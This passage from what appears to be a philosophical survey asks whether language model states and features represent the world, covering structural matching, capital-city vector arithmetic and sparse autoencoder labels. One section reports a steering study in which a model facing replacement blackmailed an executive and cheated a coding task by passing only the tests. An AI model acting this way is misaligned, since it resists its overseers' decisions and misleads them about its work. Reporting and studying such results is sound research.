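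His two arguments also have different implications for models that control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that training for some recent models rewards actions that have the right effect on the world, so these models depend less on borrowed judgments. Cojocariu would still deny that they are grounded, because he thinks training on large batches of data, even with a camera, is no substitute for an organism's own history of encounters with things that matter to it.

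## Whether matching structure is enough to represent the world

Some philosophers hold that a state can be about something because of its structure, either as well as its history or instead of it. A structural correspondence matches each internal state with an outside thing so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things, just as the dots and lines on a good railway map connect in the same pattern as the stations and tracks. For example, the distance between two activations might mirror how different two colours look, or how many years separate two deaths. The studies of colours, places and dates all looked for such correspondences. If a correspondence is enough for content, these studies may already have found states that are about the world.

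### Laying words over things

Williams cites Søgaard, a co-author of the colour study, as someone who argues this way. Søgaard accepts that a word's meaning includes what it refers to, and he thinks a system could learn this from text alone. He reasons that people everywhere talk about the same fairly stable world, so the patterns among their words should resemble the patterns among things. Part of his evidence is that researchers can train word vectors separately on two languages and then align them without a dictionary, because the two sets have nearly the same shape. The resulting word translations are often more than 85% correct.

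To explain how words could be linked to things, Søgaard imagines a radio that receives talk programmes and has a single-pixel camera. It learns how colour words relate to one another from the programmes, and how colours relate to one another from the camera. If the two sets of relations have the same structure, the radio can match them to work out which word goes with which colour, without anyone having pointed out examples. He allows an exception for colour terms spaced equally on a sphere, since several matches would then fit equally well.

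He also tried something similar with BERT and a network that classifies photographs. He fitted a linear mapping between the two on a few pairs of images and words, then used it to look for the word for new images among 79,059 candidates. The right word was among the 100 nearest in 68% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Larger language models did better.

The match is impressive, but the mapping needed labelled pairs, and Bender and Koller's test has none because its photographs are unlabelled. Søgaard expects that labelled pairs will eventually be unnecessary. The image network had also learned from photographs that people had sorted into named categories, so its vectors may partly reflect human vocabulary.

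Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object more generally that two systems can organise information in the same way without this settling what either system's states are about. They also report work by Gröger and colleagues showing that larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches. When Gröger's team allowed for this, much of the similarity that earlier researchers had measured between models disappeared, though some local similarity remained. Søgaard's result is less vulnerable to this problem because he tested the mapping on pairs he had not used to fit it.

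### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", which picks out no particular object, and "aphid-sized accordion", which picks out nothing. Even "postage stamp" could apply to very different things. A country could make its stamps from clear glass or make them too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody considered all these cases when learning the word, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things it picks out cannot determine the concept. The cases share a role, in which someone pays for the item and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

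According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill use the physics equation f = ma as an example. Most people can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can still understand how the equation relates force, mass and acceleration.

If meaning lies in relations among internal states, a model's training data and design cannot settle whether it has meaning, so interpretability researchers have to examine those states. Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal conceptual roles because human concepts produced the text, just as measurements of the moon's movements can lead to a theory of gravity because gravity produced the movements.

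They treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, which matters for some words and not others. Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. But people who did not know that water is H₂O also lacked part of the role of "water", and the word still meant something to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this view as one of three kinds of reply to the sceptics. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

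Much of the internal evidence for this view concerns similarity, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. Someone who grasps "stamp" can infer that a letter without a stamp may not arrive. Having similar vectors for "stamp" and "letter" does not by itself support that inference.

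The equation f = ma also illustrates a deeper difficulty. Since m × a equals a × m, the equation would still hold if "mass" and "acceleration" were swapped throughout, so no one could tell from it alone which is which. Other laws would distinguish the two, but they introduce further terms, whose meanings would also have to come from relations. Piantadosi and Hill write that the right relations among concepts allow one to determine what a word refers to. If an argument from 1928 is right, relations alone can't do this.

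### Any four objects will do

Bertrand Russell argued that people can know the structure of the external world but nothing else about it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), which defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are.

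For example, simple word statistics can place the four seasons at the corners of a square. The table shows three ways to label the corners.

| Point | Usual label | Labels moved round one place | Objects on a desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Spring | Summer | Pen |
| (0, 1) | Summer | Autumn | Cup |
| (−1, 0) | Autumn | Winter | Key |
| (0, −1) | Winter | Spring | Stamp |

Moving the labels round preserves every relation, since points about 1.4 apart still stand for consecutive seasons and points 2 apart still stand for opposite ones. Of the 24 ways to assign four seasons to four corners, eight work equally well. With twelve months spaced evenly on a circle, 24 of the 479,001,600 possible assignments work, so the structure rules out almost all of them but doesn't determine which point stands for January.

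Søgaard's exception for equally spaced colours covers cases like these, although any symmetrical arrangement would raise the same problem. He could reply that real vocabularies are too irregular for this to matter much. People write about December and March differently, so a detailed enough representation of the months would probably match the calendar in only one way.

Making the structure irregular doesn't rule out a match with the objects on the desk. Suppose we call two of them "partners" if they are the pen and the cup, the cup and the key, the key and the stamp, or the stamp and the pen. Neighbouring points then correspond perfectly to partners. The relation is artificial, but on Russell's own definition any set of pairs counts as a relation. The same method works for a lopsided arrangement of a thousand points and any thousand objects. Newman concludes that if all we know is that some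 relation gives the world a certain structure, we know nothing about the world except how many things it contains. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that the rest follows from logic, so we need observation only to find the number.

Newman adds that a claim about structure becomes informative when it concerns a definite relation given in advance. The colour researchers used such a relation, an established colour space, so their comparison could have failed and its result is not trivial. But the researchers chose that relation themselves. If a state's content depends on structure, something about the model itself has to make differences between colours matter more than an invented relation among objects on a desk.

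### Two tests for a useful match

Most philosophers who defend structural accounts agree that a correspondence is not enough by itself. Williams follows them in requiring that the system exploit it, meaning that using the correspondence explains the system's success at some task. The standard example is a rat's place cells, brain cells that each respond when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these links to find a short path to a goal, which works because the links match the layout of the place.

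Williams divides exploitation into two requirements. One is causal sensitivity, which means that the system's processing must respond to the relation among its internal states. He borrows an example from Nicholas Shea, in which the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour. Their shades might happen to mirror some pattern in the person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they represent nothing.

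The other requirement is success relevance, which means that the system's success must depend on how closely its internal structure matches the outside one. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could, by chance, mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain might even be sensitive to those internal distances. But the resemblance doesn't help the frog catch flies, so its brain does not represent the asteroids.

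These requirements handle Newman's problem well. A model may be sensitive to how its states for the seasons are arranged, but its success doesn't depend on the pen and the cup. The requirements also help to choose among the eight ways of labelling the square. If activity at (1, 0) makes "blossom" more probable and the model predicts better as a result, that point corresponds to spring rather than summer. This doesn't settle whether the point corresponds to the season or to the word "spring".

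Few experiments test for the kind of causal sensitivity that Williams requires. An edit that flips a disc inside Othello-GPT shows that later layers use the state for that square, but not that they respond to a relation between states, such as the distance or direction from one to another. For evidence that a model responds to such relations, Williams turns to a study of capital cities.

### Adding "the capital of"

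The study builds on a discovery about simple word vectors. Suppose the vector for "France" is (2, 1) and the vector for "Paris" is (2, 4). Subtracting "France" from "Paris" gives (0, 3). If "Italy" is at (5, 1), adding (0, 3) gives (5, 4), and in a well-organised set of vectors "Rome" will be close to that point. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that real vectors, which have hundreds of numbers each, often behave like this.

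Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a similar step inside transformers. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, a question and answer about the capital of France, then a question about the capital of Poland. At each layer they converted the activation into a prediction, as though that layer were the last. In the later layers, the top prediction was "Poland" until the MLP at layer 19 added a vector that changed it to "Warsaw".

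They then put this vector into unrelated text. One input repeated the words "table mug free China", which leads the model to predict "China" next, and nothing in it refers to capitals. When they replaced the output of six late MLPs with the vector from the Polish question, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

The table shows how the method did across all the countries and territories they tried, and how similar vectors did on two other tasks.

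| Task | Example | Target became the top prediction | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | China, Beijing | 21.3% | About 37% |
| Capitalise the word | brown, Brown | 53.5% | About 4% |
| Give the past tense | abolish, abolished | 7.8% | About 19% |

On average, the correct capital rose from roughly tenth place to third. In a separate test on American states and their capitals, the edit had no real effect in about 20% of cases. Merullo and colleagues suspect that failures are more common for countries because the model had learned only weak links between rarely mentioned countries and their capitals. When they repeated the edits on a larger model, GPT-J, the effect on capitals was weaker.

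The mechanism seems to be specific to information stored during training. When the prompt itself stated that Warsaw was the capital of Poland, the model predicted "Warsaw" without first predicting "Poland", and removing late MLPs did much less damage. This makes the study more relevant to knowledge about the world than the Othello experiments, in which the model could work out everything from its input.

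The result is reasonable but incomplete evidence of causal sensitivity. A single vector taken from one question led to different capitals for different countries, so the model's states for countries and capitals must be related in a partly regular way that affects its output. Williams openly speculates that the model might compute the difference between "France" and "Paris" from the example in the prompt and then apply it to "Poland". Merullo and colleagues did not show this, and they found the mechanism only for relations that pair each item with exactly one other. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) likewise reports that many relations fail tests of vector arithmetic, including one involving national parks.

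The study provides much less evidence about what the relation corresponds to outside the model. The edit worked best for capitalizing words, and the relation between "brown" and "Brown" is entirely a matter of spelling. A mechanism that handles both this task and naming capital cities could be moving from a country to its capital, or from one word to another that often appears with it. The failures don't settle which, because a model that had learned only word associations would do worse on countries that people seldom mention, but so would a model or a person that had learned geography from books.

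### A match inherited from text

If a model's states closely mirror the statistics of text, and those statistics closely mirror the world, then the states will also mirror the world. That resemblance to the world might explain nothing about how the model works. In Williams's example, a model may be using the way people write about "turquoise" and "navy", with the match to the colours themselves being a side effect. This is plausible because word counts alone recover part of the structure of colour and geography.

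Williams proposes fitting a model's activations to either the real capitals or the most common word pairs, which could separate the two explanations. Besides Australia, he suggests testing Nigeria, which may appear in text more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could also make the activations match each set of pairs less closely, since the two explanations predict different effects on the model's performance on its training task.

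| Change to the model's states | If it relies on real capitals | If it relies on common word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Closer match with real capitals | Larger improvement | Smaller improvement, or none |
| Closer match with common word pairs | Smaller improvement, or none | Larger improvement |
| Looser match with real capitals | Larger decline | Smaller decline |
| Looser match with common word pairs | Smaller decline | Larger decline |

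The edits would have to be equally large and the test texts varied. In a travel article, "She flew to Nigeria and landed in" might well continue with "Lagos" whichever structure the model uses. A sentence about where a new ambassador to Nigeria will live is more useful, because a writer who knows the capital would probably write "Abuja" even though the word "capital" never appears. A model could also rely on both structures, or on different ones at different layers.

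The sceptic has to say in advance which statistics the model is supposed to be using. Williams has in mind associations between limited groups of words, such as countries and cities. If the sceptic includes every regularity in text, then the fact that "Abuja" usually follows "The capital of Nigeria is" becomes one more statistic. Any successful predictor will then match the statistics of text, so no experiment could count against the sceptic's explanation. That explanation can be tested only if it is simpler than a full description of how people write.

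### Balls, boxes, spheres and cubes

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) approach the same question through what a system knows. They define a world model as a causal abstraction that preserves the structure of real things and processes. For example, someone who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball uses a model of how objects move and respond to forces. They call knowledge that draws on such a model worldly knowledge. They contrast it with instrumental knowledge, the ability to perform tasks well, which they are willing to grant to language models.

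A system can match structure without representing the world. A translation program might learn how phrases in one language go with phrases in another without any knowledge of the physical world. A model asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball might likewise compare how plausible the two phrases sound, given how often such words occur together. To test whether this could explain GPT-4's answers, Yildirim and Paul asked it each of two versions of the question ten times. It answered correctly every time about a ball and a box. When they asked about a sphere and a cube, it wrongly said eight times that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier.

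The physics is the same in both questions, so a system that relied on a model of the objects should give the same answer to both. Newer models may well do so, but the method is still useful because it distinguishes knowledge of things from familiarity with wording without access to activations. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the system might have a good model of balancing and fail to apply it to the less common words.

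Yildirim and Paul regard Othello-GPT as a sign that next-token prediction can recover a world model, but they share the usual doubts about extending the result from a small game to language. They add that a recovered world model might take a lot of computation to run. They therefore expect a compromise in which language models acquire only as much knowledge of the world as is useful for the tasks common in their training. For example, most sentences about spilt drinks require only a rough idea of which way the liquid will flow, not its exact path.

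This fits the finding that Llama-2 encodes geography mostly by country, with some local detail. It also means that the question of whether the model represents the world may have no single answer, since the match can be close enough to matter for some tasks and too coarse for others. In a later version that Williams quotes, Yildirim and Paul add that a world model must be "behaviorally efficacious", enabling accurate planning and successful action in the real world. This is close to Williams's requirement of success relevance, and a system that only produces text meets it at best indirectly.

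### What a language model is a model of

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a language model the way philosophers of science treat a scientific model or a city map, as a tool that lets people draw conclusions about something else. He rejects the idea that structure determines what such a tool represents. An inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon, and using it to find one's way around Brussels doesn't make it a map of Brussels. He argues that what a tool represents depends on which uses are appropriate according to the people who make it and the practices that have developed around it.

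Ruyant also thinks structure would be a poor guide here, because a trained model mixes grammar, facts, anecdotes and its makers' preferences, so it matches no single thing. Its makers filter the training text, often using sources such as Wikipedia as a standard of quality, and then adjust the model to give helpful answers. He concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, meaning the kinds of text its makers consider suitable. Someone who talks to a chatbot uses it to imagine how such a conversation would go.

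He gives three reasons for thinking that the model does not represent the world directly. First, tokens are often word fragments that stand for nothing in the world, such as the "und", "es" and "ired" that some models split "undesired" into. Second, the training data consists of text. Third, the makers call these systems models of language.

None of these reasons is decisive. The letters of "Paris" do not stand for parts of Paris, but the printed word still refers to the city. Historians learn about ancient Rome largely from texts, but their conclusions are about Rome. The name "language model" describes what the systems were designed to do, and they may do other things as well.

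Ruyant also asks a different question from Williams: what a model represents to the people who use it, rather than whether states inside it represent anything during its own processing. A rat's place cells, for example, represent locations even though nobody uses the rat as a map. Ruyant regards AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a model of Go games and extends his conclusion to it. One could agree with him and still ask whether some state inside AlphaGo represents the position of a stone.

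The standards that makers apply connect the two questions. If a company's standard for appropriate text includes naming capital cities correctly, then which texts meet it depends partly on where governments sit. A model that accurately represented this class of texts would have to produce "Abuja" for Nigeria because Abuja is the capital. One way to do this would be to have internal states that track real capitals.

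## Whether human labels for features give them content

In the studies of boards, colours, places and truth, researchers chose a property first and then looked for it in a model. Sparse autoencoders reverse this order. They find directions in a model's activations without labels, and people or other models then name each direction, for example "Golden Gate Bridge". The name does not by itself show that the model has a concept of the bridge, because someone chose it after reading a few texts and it may reflect the reader's ideas more than the model's states.

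### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to copy a model's activations. It rewrites each activation x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each direction d is a feature, its weight f is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. The weights cannot be negative. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the weights, to reduce

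L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which leaves most of them at zero for any given input.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), the bias b is zero, and the autoencoder has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can copy the activation exactly by giving the first two directions strengths of 3 and 4, or by giving the third a strength of 5. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours the single feature. If that feature tends to be active on sentences about bridges, a researcher will probably call it a bridge feature. With a different set of directions, the autoencoder would have divided the same activation differently.

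Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the weighted sums accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, roughly two thirds of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

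### Naming a feature

To name a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. When there are millions of features, they usually ask a language model to suggest and score the labels. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, a model reads passages with the active words marked and rates from 1 to 5 how well they share a single property. It also rates the label, giving low scores to vague ones such as "important words".

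The best-known feature is for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that when this feature is most active, the text almost always refers to the bridge. The feature is also strongly active on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It is active on pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

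A human label for a feature may be a hypothesis about content the feature already has, much as a dictionary entry is a hypothesis about what a word means. Or the label may be the only source of that content, as with constellations. The stars of the Plough represent a plough only because people see one in them. On this second view, labelling projects human concepts onto the feature, a danger that Nanda and colleagues raised after "mine" and "yours" proved better labels for Othello discs than "black" and "white".

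If a label fits a feature poorly, the feature may have some other content, or none. A poor fit does not automatically favour projection, because a label that was the only source of a feature's content could not misdescribe that content. A good fit does not prove that a feature has content either, since the label "fire" would also fit smoke well.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how well the labels of four features fitted samples of text, using about 1,000 examples for each feature. Scores ran from 0, for an irrelevant label, to 3, for a clean fit. Texts that strongly activated a feature scored well, but scores fell as activation weakened. For example, the bridge feature is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges.

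*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that by this measure the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes water only in extreme cases. It also notes that the steering experiment set the feature far above its normal range. The experiment therefore shows little about what the feature does at its usual low strengths.

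Templeton and colleagues had already discussed the poorer fit at low strengths. They noted that the strongest activity has the most effect on the model's behaviour, and they did not expect very weak activity to mean much. They also suggested that strength could reflect how confident the model is that a concept is present, or how central an example is. These explanations are reasonable, but they change the hypothesis from "active when the text is about the bridge" to "strongly active when the text is about the bridge, and weakly active on various related things", which is harder to test.

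A label can also be too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a problem called absorption, in which a feature for "math" stays inactive on text about algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature is active instead. The penalty on total activation strength encourages this. The "math" feature then marks something like "mathematics except algebra", which few people would think of as a concept.

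The features researchers find also depend on the size of the autoencoder. Of the three autoencoders for Claude, the smallest had one "San Francisco" feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Researchers may still be discovering these features rather than inventing them, because a map that shows the city as a dot and a map that shows its districts can both be accurate. But the differences suggest that researchers partly choose the units they label. The LessWrong post raises a more serious worry, because its author could find counterparts in the largest autoencoder's list for only 7 of the 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest. A commenter replied that the published lists were probably incomplete.

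### Features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features require a trained model. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the random networks, and a language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the language model read passages with some words marked and judged whether the feature was active on those words.

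Labels for the random networks often scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, especially for the larger models. Scores were close to chance in a control where each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the result was not simply due to a faulty scoring method.

A random network still processes a given word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "bridge", and the label "the word 'bridge'" will score very well. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features did tend to be active on only one or a few different tokens. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but not in the random ones.

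The result limits what we can infer from labels, as control tasks did for probes. A high score shows that a label describes when a feature is active, but not that the model learned anything. The result casts much less doubt on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because a network with random weights has no way to connect the bridge's names in Chinese and Greek with each other or with a photograph. Heap and colleagues agree that some features of trained models clearly come from learning. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

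### Labels that predict something new

Some feature labels, unlike the names of constellations, help people predict how the things they name will behave, including in cases that nobody used to choose the label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that was active on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. The feature was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but it was inactive when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence. "Errors in code" therefore fitted better than "typing errors" or "mistakes in Python".

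The researchers then changed the feature's activation. When they raised it on a correct program, Claude produced an error message. When they lowered it on a faulty program, Claude gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. When the researchers activated this feature on a program that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum. These effects are good evidence for the labels because the output changed in the specific ways the labels predicted.

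Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with labels instead of a sparse autoencoder. They chose 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, telling it not to use the word or its direct synonyms. For each emotion, they averaged the activations across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral conversations. The resulting "desperate" vector is the direction that distinguishes stories about desperate people from stories about the other emotions.

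Since the researchers supplied the labels, the vectors might have captured only some quirk of the stories. One test used a cheerful message from someone who had taken the painkiller Tylenol and wanted more. Changing only the stated dose, from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, made the "terrified" vector more active in later layers.

Sofroniew and colleagues also added vectors to the model's activations or subtracted them. In one scenario, the model played an AI assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write a program that summed a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could cheat by writing one that worked only for the kind of list in the tests.

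| Edit | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. In the programming task, adding "desperate" made the model cheat without making its writing sound desperate, so the vector did more than change the tone of the text. It was not obvious that a direction derived from stories about people in difficult situations would affect programming. However, not every result was easy to predict from the labels, since adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less common.

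The study also includes a label that failed. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect what a speaker was feeling even when the speaker did not show it. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, while chance was about 7%. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe might have learned quirks of its training data, and did not treat the probe as evidence of a lasting emotional state.

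A further reason for caution is that a direction can fit its label well and still have only a small part in a task that the label seems to describe. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models. Probes using only these directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% and 91% accuracy. But removing the directions lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. On film reviews, the differences were smaller still and not statistically significant. These models and tasks are very different from those in the Claude study, so the two results can both be right.

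### The bridge, or text that mentions it

The best features are hard to explain as pure projection by the people who label them, but several labels can still fit the same feature. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* calls one feature the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, while another Anthropic summary describes it as sensitive to mentions of the bridge. Under the first description the feature is about a steel structure in California, and under the second it is about text.

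The table compares what the two labels predict. Templeton and colleagues ran the tests in the first two rows, and the other tests are hypothetical.

| Test | If the feature is about the bridge | If it is about text mentioning the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge's name in Greek | Active | Active |
| A photograph of the bridge | Active | Inactive |
| A drive from San Francisco to Sausalito, with no mention of the bridge | Active | Inactive |
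| A story about a drive across the Bay Bridge, with that bridge's feature swapped for this one | The driver arrives in Marin County, not Oakland | The bridge's name changes, but the destination may not |
| The bridge closes overnight and nobody has written about it yet | No change | No change |

The photographs are evidence against the second label as worded, but not against a broader one such as "text or pictures depicting the bridge". Claude 3 Sonnet can process images as well as text, so this result provides little evidence about models trained on text alone.

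The drive to Sausalito would be a better test for those models. The most direct route crosses the bridge, so a model that tracked the journey might represent the bridge even if the text didn't name it. But the names of the two towns might also activate the feature because they often appear in text about the bridge. Researchers could check this with a story about taking the ferry between the same two towns. If the feature were active for the drive but not for the ferry, it would be responding to the situation described and not just to words that often appear together.

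The swap would test whether the model uses the feature as it would use information about a bridge. Ideally, the swap would change the driver's destination and the colour of the towers without changing the driver's name or the weather.

Neither test could rule out every label that concerns text. A sceptic could say that the feature tracks "what people would write about a situation involving the bridge". People who write about driving north across the bridge know where it leads, so this label also predicts that the driver will arrive in Marin County. The overnight closure does not help, because the feature would stay the same under either label. Choosing between these labels requires knowing what the feature is supposed to do.

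### The Roman concrete argument

Training is one possible source of such functions. Williams suggests another in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026). On this account, a system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is one of its functions, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next token. The parts of the system get their functions from what they contribute to that purpose.

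Williams considers the philosopher Hurshman's objection that engineers do not know what most parts of a neural network do, and so cannot intend those parts to do anything. He answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so Williams concludes that the minerals had the function of forming the structures.

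The same reasoning applies to the bridge feature. Suppose a tourist office uses Claude to answer visitors' questions, and the feature helps by carrying information about the Golden Gate Bridge. Carrying that information is then the feature's function, whether or not anyone has found or named it. If the feature becomes active when a visitor asks about the Bay Bridge, and the visitor gets the wrong directions as a result, it has misrepresented which bridge the visitor meant. This position falls between discovery and projection, because the content depends on people's purposes but not on their labels, which can be wrong.

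Williams argues that this account suits interpretability research better than one based on training history, because researchers usually want to know why a model fails at the task people now use it for. On Williams's view, unlike Coelho Mollo and Millière's, the states of the untrained network that happens to match a trained chatbot could be about the world as soon as people used the network to answer questions.

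The drawback of this account is that a feature's content can change with the user. If a linguist uses the same model to estimate how often people mention the bridge, the feature may have the function of tracking mentions, while for the tourist office it has the function of tracking the bridge. Both labels would be correct, although nothing inside the model differs. People who expect each of a model's states to be about one fixed thing will probably see this as a reason to reject the account.

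Such content also probably would not be the model's own. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning that does not come from people, and the content that deployment functions give features does come from people. It depends on people less than the meaning of print on a page does, since the feature can do its job without anyone interpreting it. A closer comparison is a car's fuel gauge, which can be wrong about how much petrol is in the tank because people installed it to show that, though nobody thinks the gauge believes anything about petrol. Deployment functions could therefore explain how a feature can be accurate or inaccurate about the bridge without showing that the model believes anything about it.

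### From concepts to beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers argues that finding a model's concepts would still leave its beliefs and goals unknown. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the complete proposition were known, the model could believe it, aim at it or merely suppose it. Some features may not be concepts. Claude has a feature that is active when its answers are sycophantic, but this may correspond to a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than the concept of sycophancy, since a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery.

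The label "desperate" on an emotion vector likewise does not specify who is desperate, or whether the model believes that anyone is. The vector was active while Claude planned the blackmail, but also while it read a panicked email from the executive. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors are not tied to a particular character and mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text that comes next. They also stress that their results do not show that the model feels anything.

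Chalmers proposes a long-term goal he calls thought logging, which means producing a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning the game and a probability of 0.8 that a certain move will win it. To derive such a list from activations, researchers would need what Chalmers calls psychosemantics, a theory of which physical or computational facts give a system a particular belief or goal.

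Most existing theories of content explain what a state represents by what usually activates it, by what it then leads the system to do, or by both. Researchers who label a feature from the examples that activate it most rely on the first idea, and those who test the label by steering rely on the second. Both groups therefore assume part of a theory of content, often without saying so. Chalmers thinks neither idea is likely to be enough alone. The first works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The second handles abstract concepts better but often leaves it unclear exactly what a state is about.

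Content may also depend on things outside the model. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different chemical looks and behaves just like water, and argued that the word "water" refers to that chemical when people there use it. Similarly, a copy of Claude trained on text from a planet with a duplicate of the Golden Gate Bridge could have the same weights and activations, but its bridge feature would be about the duplicate. A sparse autoencoder could not reveal this difference because it analyzes only the activations.

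Chalmers suggests that researchers could include facts about a system's surroundings when they interpret it. They could also limit themselves to content that depends only on what is inside the system, and describe it with phrases such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". He thinks this would be enough for many purposes. He also doesn't think researchers must wait for a complete theory of content. A partial theory might work for some systems or some kinds of belief, and AI models are good for testing one because researchers can inspect almost everything that happens inside them.

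## What internal evidence adds to the case that a model's words refer

Even if a state inside a language model is about the Golden Gate Bridge, the words "Golden Gate Bridge" in the model's output may not refer to the bridge. Goldstein and Levinstein limit their claim to activations, and their example of a speaker who sounds out French phonetically shows why. She may have many true beliefs about Paris, but they play no part in her saying "Paris est en France", so they can't give her sentence its meaning.

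Editing a model's activations can change which word it produces, so an internal state can help cause the word. But a word need not refer to what caused it. Nervousness makes people say "um", for example, but "um" does not refer to nervousness.

Words can also refer when no mind produces them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine that a loose page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. If a photocopier can produce words that refer, perhaps a language model can too, whatever its activations contain.

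### Luke and the ants

Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view to language models. They imagine a picnic where ants happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" just as Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke has said something false, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants have not said anything.

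Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. He got it from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake, and he knows nothing else about Peano. His mistake is still about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. The word's history connects it to Peano, because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to people who can.

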